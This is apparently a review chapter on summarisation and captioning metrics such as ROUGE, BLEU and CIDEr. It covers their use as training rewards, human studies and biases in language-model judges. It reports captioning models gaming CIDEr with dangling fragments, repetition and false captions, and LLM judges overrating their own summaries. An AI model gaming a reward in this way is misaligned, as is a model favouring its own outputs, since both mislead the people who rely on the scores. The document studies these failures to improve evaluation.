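Experiments with CIDEr come from image captioning, where it became a popular reward. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) developed the training method that Paulus and colleagues later used for summaries. They trained a separate version of the same captioning model on each of four metrics, then scored every version on all four.

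| Scored by | Word prediction | CIDEr training | BLEU training | ROUGE-L training | METEOR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

The version trained on each metric scored highest on that metric. Training on CIDEr brought the broadest gains, while training on METEOR lowered the other three scores. The comparison used only automatic scores, so it can't show which captions people would prefer.

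Rennie and colleagues trained a captioning model with CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr designed to resist gaming, as the reward. At first, most of the gains still came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a" at the ends of captions. The researchers solved this by counting the end of the sentence as a word. A caption that stopped after "with a" then scored lower because it contained a sequence that complete captions lack.

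Other captioning models exploited CIDEr in different ways. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) quotes the caption "a little girl holding a cat in a of a". It explains that CIDEr penalises short captions but gives common phrases little weight, so a model can add common words to reach the right length. *CIDEr-R* reports that models trained on CIDEr-D are more likely to repeat words when the references vary widely in length. One described a cat "sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror". Summaries vary in length by many more words than captions do, so a summariser trained on CIDEr-D might well learn to repeat words too.

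People have nevertheless judged CIDEr training fairly favorably. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) combined a CIDEr reward with word prediction and asked people to compare captions for 250 videos. People found the CIDEr-trained model's caption more relevant for 21.6% of videos and the word-prediction model's for 13.6%, with no clear difference for the rest. The two models were about equally readable. With BLEU as the reward instead, the BLEU score rose, but people rated the captions below those from word prediction.

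CIDEr also gave high scores to some plainly false captions. For a reference about a man and a woman swimming in a pool, "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" scored 192.5, more than twice the trained models' average on either dataset. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore subtracted a penalty from the score whenever a classifier indicated that the caption didn't follow from any reference. The average CIDEr-D score rose only from 51.0 to 51.7, but people found the new model's captions more relevant for 18.4% of videos and the old model's for 11.6%.

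Liu, Zhu and colleagues also had people rate image captions, and the raters found 38% acceptable from a model trained on word prediction, compared with 87% of human captions. Training on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE raised the model's share of acceptable captions significantly. Training on SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr, raised it by another four percentage points, but the SPIDEr model scored lower on every metric in the mixture. Those metrics therefore ranked the two models in the opposite order from the raters.

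Neither NIST nor MAUVE was the reward in any of these experiments.

### A better result with strong references

The most favourable evidence for using an overlap metric as a reward comes from chatbots. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to whichever of two chatbot answers the user preferred. With five references written by language models, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with about 76% to 78% for two large reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU when both had one reference.

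BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. It was above 72% with a single reference written by a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% with one written by a very small model, which was worse than choosing by length.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 57% for ROUGE on Reddit summaries, because Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries by the same model. The chatbot answers usually came from different models, which makes differences in quality easier to see.

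Chang and colleagues then used BLEU for training. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the training made answers with above-average BLEU more likely and the others less likely. They used the 5,000 requests on which the untrained model's BLEU was lowest, most of which were writing tasks. The references came from an existing collection, and people had written slightly under half of those in the pool the researchers chose from. The table gives average scores on four tests of how well a model follows instructions, as judged by a language model.

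| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model as reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training on BLEU scores improved all three models almost as much as training on the reward model's scores, and more on Llama. Random rewards helped the larger Qwen model little and made the smaller one worse, so further training alone doesn't explain the gains. An automatic fact-checker rated the BLEU-trained model's answers as more accurate than those of the model trained with the reward model on two of three question sets, and about as accurate on the third.

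The paper's human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two of its authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the reward-trained model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The result rules out a collapse like the one Paulus and colleagues saw, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

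Several things differ from the earlier failures:

- The references were fuller. Some CNN/DailyMail references leave out a key fact because the headline already gave it.
- Many of the requests had requirements that a good reference meets visibly, such as a correct figure, a particular language or a layout. Two good summaries can differ in which facts they include.
- The starting models were stronger. Paulus and colleagues trained a small network on news articles, while Qwen and Llama had already learned to write from vast amounts of text. Llama still needed extra training on instructions before the BLEU training began.

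Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. More references are evidently not enough, because BLEU failed as a reward for Pasunuru and Bansal even with 20 human references per video. Chang and colleagues did train Qwen2.5-7B on references from different language models. References that gave BLEU better agreement with people also tended to produce better models. However, the correlation was only 0.34 and, with so few reference models, could easily be due to chance.

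Chang and colleagues showed that an overlap reward can work under favourable conditions, but they did not test summarisation. Some recent systems use other rewards. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards a summariser for covering the right topics at a suitable length. In captioning, *VCap* (2026) uses a model to judge each caption against the image, with the reference only as extra information.

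### Comparing a tuned system with an untuned one

If one system was trained on ROUGE and the other wasn't, a higher ROUGE score for the first shows that the training worked, but not that the summaries are better. Subtracting a fixed number of points from the first system's score wouldn't make the comparison fair. In the study by Paulus and colleagues, a gain of 3.6 ROUGE-L points came with a large fall in readability, and a gain of 1.4 points came with a slight rise.

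Scoring a system on a metric related to the one it was trained on is only a partial check. ROUGE-2 put the combined training only 0.07 points ahead of training on ROUGE-L alone, but it still ranked the unreadable summaries above those from word prediction. Training a captioning model on ROUGE-L raised its CIDEr score from 90.9 to 97.7. Overlap metrics reward many of the same matches, so tuning on one often raises scores on the others.

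Training on reference summaries can also give a system an advantage on ROUGE, even when ROUGE is not used as a reward. Stiennon and colleagues compared a model trained on CNN/DailyMail references with one trained on human preferences about Reddit posts. On news articles, the reference-trained model had a much higher ROUGE score, but raters gave the two similar marks for overall quality, 5.4 and 5.25 out of 7. The preference-trained model's summaries were little more than half as long. Older, tuned summarisers have the same advantage when researchers compare them with general language models.

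The settings used to generate summaries can change which model gets the higher ROUGE score. On Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that supervised models scored slightly higher than models trained on human preferences when all the models always chose the most likely next word. When words were chosen more randomly, the models trained on human preferences scored higher. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best ROUGE score is also optimising ROUGE, although less strongly than by training on it.

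Papers should therefore report whether the developers used ROUGE to train the model, choose a version of it or choose its settings. Tuning two systems the same way makes the comparison fairer, but the one that scores higher may just be better at raising ROUGE. To find out which one writes better summaries, researchers need people to compare the finished summaries, including their readability and accuracy.

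## Human comparisons of language-model summaries

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues had people compare summaries from a general language model with summaries from systems trained for the task. People preferred the general model's summaries, although these had far lower ROUGE scores.

The general model was GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), which was told only to summarise each article in a given number of sentences. The researchers compared it with BRIO, which had separate versions trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and T0, which was trained on many tasks, using data that included both datasets. They used 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published between March and June 2022, to avoid any that might have been in GPT-3's training data. For each article, three people chose the best and worst summary, and could pick more than one. The table gives the majority choices, with ROUGE-1 scores from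 500 older articles in each dataset.

| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-1, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.9 | 57% | 15% | 28.8 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.5 | 20% | 56% | 49.7 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.1 | 30% | 29% | 44.2 |

On the BBC articles, people ranked the three systems in the opposite order from ROUGE (a tau of −1). BRIO's ROUGE-1 lead over GPT-3 was 6.6 points on CNN and 20.9 on XSum, compared with a typical published gain of about half a point. Until then, researchers had considered gaps of five points or more fairly reliable. The scores and the preferences come from different articles, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

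GPT-3's summaries were about nine words longer on average, but length explains little of the preference. The difference in length between GPT-3's summary and the runner-up's had a correlation with the difference in votes of only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. The summaries also differed in content. For a CNN story about mortgages, BRIO's summary opened with the exact average rate for a 30-year mortgage that week, 5.09%. GPT-3's began "Mortgage rates have fallen slightly in the past few weeks" and then explained what the US central bank was doing about inflation, which BRIO's left out.

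For about 30% of the BBC articles, BRIO's first attempt was very poor (a photo credit, for example) because it had been trained on XSum articles, which have their first sentence removed. The researchers replaced these attempts with better ones where they could. People still chose BRIO's summary as the worst for most BBC articles, often because it was misleading or wrong.

### Why trained systems score higher

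A trained system picks up its references' length as well as their style and content, and length is the easiest of these to check. With one reference, ROUGE-1 F1 is:

F1 = 2 × matching words / (summary length + reference length)

XSum's reference summaries average 23 words. BRIO's summaries of the BBC articles averaged 20 words and GPT-3's averaged 28. If the lengths were similar on XSum, the ROUGE scores imply that the average BRIO summary shared about 11 words with its reference and the average GPT-3 summary about 7. Cutting GPT-3's summaries to 20 words without losing any matching words would raise their score from 29 to about 34. By this rough estimate, length explains about 5 points of the 21-point gap between the two models, and most of the rest comes from BRIO using more of the reference's words.

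T0 beat GPT-3 by 3.2, 4.3 and 15.4 ROUGE-1 points on CNN, DailyMail and XSum, which it had trained on. It scored 1.8 points lower than GPT-3 on Newsroom, a fourth news dataset that it hadn't trained on. PEGASUS, a summariser with a version trained on each dataset, beat GPT-3 on Newsroom by nearly 12 points. This pattern is what one would expect if familiarity with the references raises the score, although Newsroom differs from the other datasets in other ways too.

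Zhang and colleagues asked Instruct Davinci for one-sentence summaries of XSum articles, first with only an instruction and then with five XSum articles and their reference summaries as examples. With the examples, the model's coherence rating rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5, but the share of its summaries that raters judged faithful fell from 97% to 77%. Five references were apparently enough for the model to pick up both their coherence and their tendency to include unsupported facts. A developer who trains a model on thousands of these references and then scores it against similar ones rewards both traits.

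### What better references changed

Zhang and colleagues also had people rate the scraped references, along with summaries from ten language models and two trained systems. The table shows those ratings and the system-level tau between ROUGE-L scores and human ratings.

| Quality | CNN/DailyMail reference | ROUGE-L's tau | XSum reference | ROUGE-L's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84% | 0.54 | 37% | −0.27 |
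| Coherence | 3.20 | 0.48 | 4.13 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 3.94 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 0.30 |

ROUGE-L agreed most with human judgments on the qualities that the references had. On XSum, it agreed well with them on coherence, but its ranking of systems had a slight negative correlation with the human ranking on faithfulness. This makes sense because being faithful doesn't raise a summary's ROUGE-L score if the reference is unfaithful.

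The researchers then rescored the systems on XSum against the freelance writers' summaries, and the negative correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness became clearly positive. They call this an initial study, and it covers one metric and one quality on 50 articles. The writers also had the full article, including the first sentence that XSum removes, so their summaries had an advantage beyond better writing. But the systems' summaries and the ratings stayed the same, so the references must have caused much of the earlier disagreement.

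Poor references distorted comparisons most when the systems were of different kinds. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L still scored the trained systems too high relative to the language models. When two language models differed by more than five ROUGE-L points, people usually preferred the higher-scoring one too. A large gap can therefore help a developer choose between two general models, though gaps that large are rare in practice.

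Good references don't show which summaries people prefer, however. When Zhang and colleagues compared the freelancers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's, raters were evenly split overall. The researchers had matched the average lengths, at 53 and 52 words, by asking the model for 25 words because it exceeded its limits. One rater had also written some of the summaries and, like the other writers, paraphrased heavily. That rater still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, although they copied more from the source text. The way people write summaries may therefore differ from what they want to read.

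### Newer models and harder documents

Models have become much stronger since that even split in 2023, but raters in Liu and colleagues' *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* preferred human summaries. They ranked the human summary above that of each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. When the five models acted as judges, without voting on their own summaries, the human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons.

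The documents were much harder to summarize than a news story of a few hundred words. They included Chinese web novels, research papers, sets of ten news articles, recorded conference talks and EU laws in 24 languages. When model judges rated the research-paper summaries, human-written ones led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 points for the longest third.

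The references were better too. Editors had written the synopses of the novels, and the EU had published official summaries of its laws. The researchers also paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries from the same instructions as the models, to check that the models weren't at a disadvantage against the existing references or helped by having seen them in training. The workers had up to two hours for each summary, far longer than Zhang's freelancers typically took. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. For research papers, the informativeness lead rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points.

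For each dataset, one specialist with a doctorate rated 20 sets of summaries, and candidates qualified as raters only if their ratings correlated with the specialist's at 0.65 or higher on every quality. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed, and the researchers later excluded anyone who drifted too far from the other raters. Alpha was 0.70 to 0.84, compared with 0.07 for overall preference in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but selecting raters this way makes high agreement likely. The raters' preferences may also resemble a specialist's more than an ordinary reader's.

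Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because asking raters for a single overall choice rewards fluent writing. Their own raters did score GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence than the human ones. But the 66% to 90% figure also comes from overall rankings, so asking for an overall choice can't be the whole explanation. Raters may have paid more attention to content because they also scored informativeness and faithfulness. Length doesn't explain the human lead either, because the human summaries were shorter.

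Other recent comparisons found smaller differences between human and model summaries. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists rated human summaries slightly above those from three older models, and 52% of responses ranked the human summary first. Readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) chose research abstracts written by people and by a model about equally often (27% to 28%), and most often preferred human abstracts that a model had edited (45%). The students who rated GUMSum summaries for Casola and colleagues also gave human and model summaries similar scores. The human advantage seems to be largest when documents are long or difficult and raters check the content carefully, but nobody has varied the documents, writers and raters one at a time.

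### Human summaries as a standard

If people still write better summaries of difficult documents, human references remain a worthwhile target. But the model that matches the most words in a reference isn't necessarily closest to it in quality, since it may reuse the reference's phrases and still miss the main finding. Liu and colleagues didn't compare overlap scores with their ratings, so their study doesn't show whether models with higher overlap write better summaries.

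Their data suggest some difficulties with using human summaries as references. The human summaries used a wider vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely, which makes them harder to match word for word. They also contained true facts that the source lacked. When checked only against the research paper, the human summaries of research had an average factuality score of 0.69, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the models. The human score recovered when the checking software could also search the web. A science journalist may explain what a protein does even if the paper doesn't. A model that includes only what is in the paper then loses recall against an accurate reference, just as it would if the reference contained an invented fact.

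The comparisons also depend on what counts as a human reference. For conference talks, the references were the abstracts of the speakers' papers, which may mention results that the talks left out. The origin of the references in the news dataset, DiverseSumm, is less clear. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) describes them as "human-validated", which needn't mean that a person wrote them. According to *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025), each story in the dataset comes with one to ten questions linked to articles that answer them. The newly written summaries are therefore the better evidence on that dataset, and they also scored 0.44 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness.

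### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no reference, so it avoids these problems, and it can recognise a paraphrase. It brings biases of its own.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, choose between human and machine summaries. The human summaries, all 95 to 105 words long, came from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles. The researchers showed each model every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same. They measured the machine summary's overlap with the human one as the average of two ROUGE and two BLEU scores.

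The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but one chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell. When overlap was high, the judges mostly chose by position. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter judge, chose the machine summary less than 25% of the time once average overlap passed 0.5.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a judge has no basis for preferring one of two nearly identical texts, and any steady preference will show more clearly as the texts diverge. That does not explain why the judges preferred the machine summaries. They may have been right about some pairs, since Zhang's raters also scored most systems above the CNN/DailyMail references. Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings that could settle this. But the judges also favoured summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, so better quality is a less convincing explanation.

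The five large models used as judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* preferred the human summaries, so model judges aren't always biased toward machine writing. They agreed with the raters' majority on 72% to 84% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. However, they favoured their own summaries. Claude's summaries scored 0.49 points below the human ones on faithfulness when the other four models judged them, and 0.26 points below when Claude's scores were included. Since Claude was one of five judges, this 0.23-point change means it scored its own summaries, relative to the human ones, about 5 × 0.23 = 1.15 points higher than the other judges did on a five-point scale.

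This habit varies between models. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. Leaving out each model's vote on itself, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids both biases.

Length and order also affect which summary judges prefer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, and the average difference between winner and loser was 13 to 14 words. After the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

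Even when the two summaries were equally long, swapping their order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Random guessing would reverse it in half. Most judges favoured the summary placed next to the article. Disagreements between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when the prompt allowed ties and asked the judge to reflect on each criterion before deciding. These tests measure only consistency, so a judge could pass them all and still always choose the wrong summary.

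### How judges differ from people

How well automatic scores agree with human ratings depends on who the raters are. Narayanan scored the *SummEval* summaries with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. The largest model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the dimension, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Making the model 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 and left the correlation with the crowd near zero. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model's did, so the model isn't the cause of that gap, but a developer who validated it only on the crowd's ratings would have rejected it.

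The dimensions that are hard to rate also differ between LLM judges and people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used 17 LLM judges on the same summaries. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the dimension, and called a case hard if the actual ratings were far from the prediction. For consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%.

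That difference persisted among the better judges, those with at least 7 billion parameters. Their estimates of summary quality correlated with the experts' at 0.69, but their estimates of difficulty at only 0.09. The judges were thus least predictable on factual accuracy, where ROUGE is also weak. The largest judge had 14 billion parameters, so bigger models may do better.

LLM judges sometimes report scores that disagree with experts' ratings. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters. The models' agreement with the experts (alpha) was 0.48 to 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency, which is worse than chance. The researchers suspect that the low fluency agreement came from their instructions, which told the judges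 to look for formatting problems. Every summary in *SummEval* is in lower case, and the judges may have counted that as a fault.

Haldar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activations. For fluency, it reached an alpha of 0.56 with Gemma and 0.60 with Qwen, so the activations evidently contained information about fluency that the judges' scores didn't reflect. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it was trained on 1,280 expert ratings and could have learned which systems usually wrote fluently.

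Claims that automated judges match or beat human raters need a fair baseline. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that the usual comparison, which uses a pooled human label, often made the judges look as good as human raters or better. With a matched human baseline, human raters did better overall on all three of its benchmarks, one of which covered summaries of program code.

Simple arithmetic shows how pooling can mislead. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, and a judge is exactly as good as one more rater. Averaging three raters cancels some of their individual errors, so the judge's correlation with their average is:

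0.5 / √((1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3) = 0.61

The judge appears better than people (0.61 against 0.50), although it is no better than any of them. Comparing each person with the average of the others removes most of this advantage. When Narayanan made this comparison, one expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the rest of the panel's, averaged over the four dimensions, while the largest judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the full panel's. The experts' figure is probably inflated because they had seen one another's scores before the second round.

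## Tests on long documents, medical records and other languages

Most of the human ratings described so far are of summaries of English news articles a few hundred words long. Scientific papers and government reports are many times longer, a doctor summarising a hospital stay knows things that the notes leave out, and a single Hebrew word can express what takes three words in English. Any of these differences could change how well the words a summary shares with a reference indicate its quality.

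### Seven datasets

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics with human ratings on seven datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau for accuracy (consistency with the source) and for coverage of the important content.

| Dataset | Compared | ROUGE-L, accuracy | ROUGE-L, coverage | BLEU, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* news | 16 systems | 0.55 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
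| Scientific papers | 12 systems | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.61 |
| Government reports | 12 systems | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Patents | 5 systems | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.80 |
| Reddit posts | summaries | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| XSum news | summaries | −0.02 | not rated | −0.11 |
| CNN/DailyMail news | summaries | 0.30 | not rated | 0.07 |

The paper lists 23 systems for *SummEval* and six for patents, but its correlations are consistent with 16 and five systems, respectively. The last three rows evidently give summary-level correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

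The researchers' results are more mixed than their conclusion that overlap metrics work moderately well on news and "fail catastrophically" on long documents. ROUGE-L's correlation with coverage on government reports is 0.55, the same as the correlation with accuracy on *SummEval* that they count as a moderate success.

The documents are probably also much shorter than reported. The study gives an average of 27,631 words for the government reports, but it also gives 105 words for XSum summaries, which are really about 20 words long. These figures look like character counts. If so, the government reports average about 4,500 words. The LLM judges in the study, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, were poor at judging coverage of these reports (tau of −0.31 to 0.02). That would be a failure on documents of moderate length rather than ones as long as a short book.

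### Overlap with the source

What these correlations mean depends on which text the researchers compared each summary with. They describe their evaluation as reference-free but don't specify the comparison text for ROUGE and BLEU. For the patents, it must have been the source document, because nobody had written reference summaries.

The *SummEval* results suggest the same. ROUGE-L, computed against the references, had a tau of only 0.15 with consistency, while copying density, computed against the article, reached 0.65. If *LLM-ReSum* also computed ROUGE-L against the article, the scores largely measured copying, and the 0.55 is no evidence about ROUGE as researchers normally use it.

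A comparison with the source also makes BLEU almost meaningless. BLEU multiplies the score of a text shorter than its reference by:

exp (1 − reference length / summary length)

With a 1,500-word patent as the reference, a 150-word summary keeps exp(−9), or about 0.01%, of its BLEU score. An earlier study of the same patents, *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reported BLEU scores close to zero.

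The BLEU results in *LLM-ReSum* look unreliable for another reason. On patents, BLEU's correlations with accuracy, coverage and clarity were −0.80, −0.74 and −0.60, while ROUGE-1's were 0.80, 0.74 and 0.60. Both metrics count shared words, so they shouldn't rank five systems in opposite orders. Either the BLEU scores were too small to rank the systems or the calculation contained an error.

That also casts doubt on the most striking result, BLEU's tau of −0.61 with accuracy on scientific papers, which means that BLEU put only 13 of 66 pairs of systems in the same order as the raters. The ratings cover only 17 papers, and all 12 systems are variants of two models.

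### Scientific papers and government reports

Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) collected the ratings for both kinds of long document in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*. They produced 12 versions of two summarisers, BART and PEGASUS, by varying how much of the document each could read and how it selected the text. Three annotators judged 204 summaries from each dataset. Relevance was the share of the reference's main ideas that a summary contained, and factual consistency was the share of the summary's sentences without errors.

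ROUGE-1 was the best of the 14 metrics at predicting relevance. Across individual summaries, its Pearson correlation was 0.29 for scientific papers and 0.53 for government reports, compared with 0.22 and 0.38 for BERTScore. Koh and colleagues say this should reassure researchers who use ROUGE to check relevance in long documents. They suspect ROUGE works because such documents use formal language, and warn that it may do worse on summaries that paraphrase more.

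The human task probably helped too, because the annotators judged relevance against the reference, as in the content-unit studies of news.

No ROUGE correlation with factual consistency was statistically significant, and all were slightly negative (−0.08 to −0.16). BLEU's correlation for scientific papers was −0.05, so the strong reversal in *LLM-ReSum* doesn't appear when the same ratings are analysed summary by summary. The best metric was a version of BARTScore trained on each dataset, which measures how likely a summarisation model is to write the summary given the document. Its correlation was 0.32 for scientific papers and 0.51 for government reports.

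One part of the experiment shows that relevance and accuracy do not always improve together. Some models received the opening of the document, while others received sentences chosen from anywhere in it to maximise ROUGE-2 with the reference. A normal test would not allow this, but it shows what a perfect selection method of this kind would achieve. Choosing sentences this way raised ROUGE-1 on government reports from 56.6 to 63.1 for the version of BART that could read about 1,000 tokens.

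The summaries written from selected sentences were more relevant on average, but often less accurate. The selected sentences came from different parts of the document, and the models made more mistakes when linking them. A sentence about "the programme" may seem to refer to a different programme once the sentence before it is removed. Many systems for long documents select text in a similar way, though without seeing the reference, so a rise in their ROUGE scores may come with more errors.

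BART and PEGASUS had similar ROUGE scores, even though the annotators found PEGASUS considerably better on relevance and accuracy.

### Patents

*LLM-ReSum* presents its patent data as a new benchmark called PatentSumEval. Summarization systems received the abstracts and legal claims of 30 patents on communication and streaming technology, and three master's students rated the summaries. The ratings for five of the systems also appear in the 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues, along with ROUGE-1 scores for the same patents.

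| System | ROUGE-1 | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.52 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 4.35 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| BART | 0.37 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 3.08 |
| LongT5 | 0.30 | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.27 |
| HUPD-T5 | 0.23 | 2.02 | 1.80 | 2.18 |

XLNet had the highest ROUGE-1 score, but people rated GPT-3.5's summaries almost two points higher for clarity. XLNet copied whole sentences, including legal boilerplate such as "The apparatus according to claim 9". Both papers say that copying gave XLNet, BART and HUPD-T5 high ROUGE scores despite poor clarity. This is clearly true of XLNet, but HUPD-T5 also copied heavily and had the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the five models.

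Length probably explains the difference. A summary can't have more matching words than it has words, so when the source serves as the reference:

ROUGE-1 F1 ≤ 2 × summary length / (summary length + source length)

ROUGE scores against the source rise with the amount of text copied. XLNet's score of 0.52 is possible only if its summaries averaged at least about 35% of the source's length. If nearly every word in HUPD-T5's summaries was copied, its score of 0.23 implies that they were about 13% as long as the source. HUPD-T5 copied short fragments that often didn't form complete statements.

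*LLM-ReSum* offers a different explanation for ROUGE-1's tau of 0.80 with accuracy on patents. In legal text, replacing a term with a near-synonym can change the meaning, so matching words should matter more. This is plausible. For example, LongT5 changed "RIBS", a patent's abbreviation for radio interface based synchronization, to "bribs". But five systems make only ten pairs, so a tau of 0.80 isn't statistically significant. The result can't separate the value of exact terms from the effect of length.

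The same caution applies to the LLM judges, some of which reached a tau of 1.0 on patents. A random ranking of five systems would be perfect about once in 120 tries. The real chance is higher because GPT-3.5 was so far ahead that almost any judge would put it first, leaving only 24 orders for the other four. The researchers also tested several judges, and several ways of combining them, on three qualities, so they had many chances to find a perfect match.

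The human ranking is uncertain. XLNet and BART differed by 0.10 points for accuracy, and LongT5 and HUPD-T5 by 0.07. Another 30 patents could easily have reversed the order of either pair. The gap between ROUGE-1's 0.80 and a judge's 1.0 comes from just one pair of systems, so these data can't show that the judge is better. The judges did rank GPT-3.5's summaries first, as the human raters did, while ROUGE-1 did not, which is consistent with the results for news.

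### Hospital discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that describes the stay and what should happen next. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, tested whether these summaries make suitable references. They gave the clinical notes for 200 hospital stays to two language models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medical Med42-v2-70B, and compared the models' summaries with the doctors'.

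Another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, split every summary into single facts and checked whether the notes given to the summarising model supported each fact and whether the other summary contained it. The notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' summaries, compared with 65.4% in Llama's and 63.5% in Med42's.

The facts missing from the notes may still be correct. On the day of discharge, a doctor may change a prescription, arrange a follow-up appointment or draw a conclusion that nobody had written down. The models also received only notes, without structured laboratory results or medication orders. A model that correctly reported every supported fact would still reproduce less than a fifth of the reference.

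Dua and colleagues therefore calculated overlap separately for facts with and without support in the notes. Facts in two independently written summaries don't pair off neatly, so they averaged the matches in both directions:

overlap = average matches / (reference facts + model facts − average matches)

Across the 200 stays, the doctors' summaries contained 6,301 supported facts, of which Llama's summaries included 2,091. Llama's summaries contained 6,814 supported facts, and 3,240 of these were in the doctors' summaries. The average number of matches is 2,665.5:

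2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 0.26

For facts without support in the notes, the average overlap was only 0.03. This number measures how often the model stated something that the doctor also wrote but that the model had not seen in the notes. The overlap for supported facts measures how far the model and the doctor chose the same information from the notes.

ROUGE-L followed overlap on unsupported facts much more closely than overlap on supported ones. Across the 200 stays, its Spearman correlation for Llama's summaries was 0.49 for unsupported facts and 0.10 for supported ones. For Med42's summaries, the figures were 0.42 and 0.21. BLEU showed the same pattern, and both metrics showed it again when the researchers repeated the study with two more models.

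Much of this is because about four-fifths of the reference's facts, and so probably most of its words, concern things missing from the model's input. A standard phrase such as "follow up with your doctor" may match those words by chance, while an accurate account of the treatment can match only the smaller part that the input supports. XSum's references also contain facts missing from the source.

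Reference length may also contribute to the correlation of 0.49. The doctors' summaries averaged 168 facts and Llama's 52. When a doctor writes less, the model has fewer unsupported facts to miss, so overlap on those facts tends to rise. ROUGE-L tends to rise too, because the two texts are closer in length. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that lucky guesses raise ROUGE-L. Controlling for length would help to separate the two explanations.

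Missing notes don't seem to explain the low share of supported facts. For 86 of the stays, the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers kept only the earliest ones. But among the 114 stays with complete notes, the share was even lower, at 14.3%.

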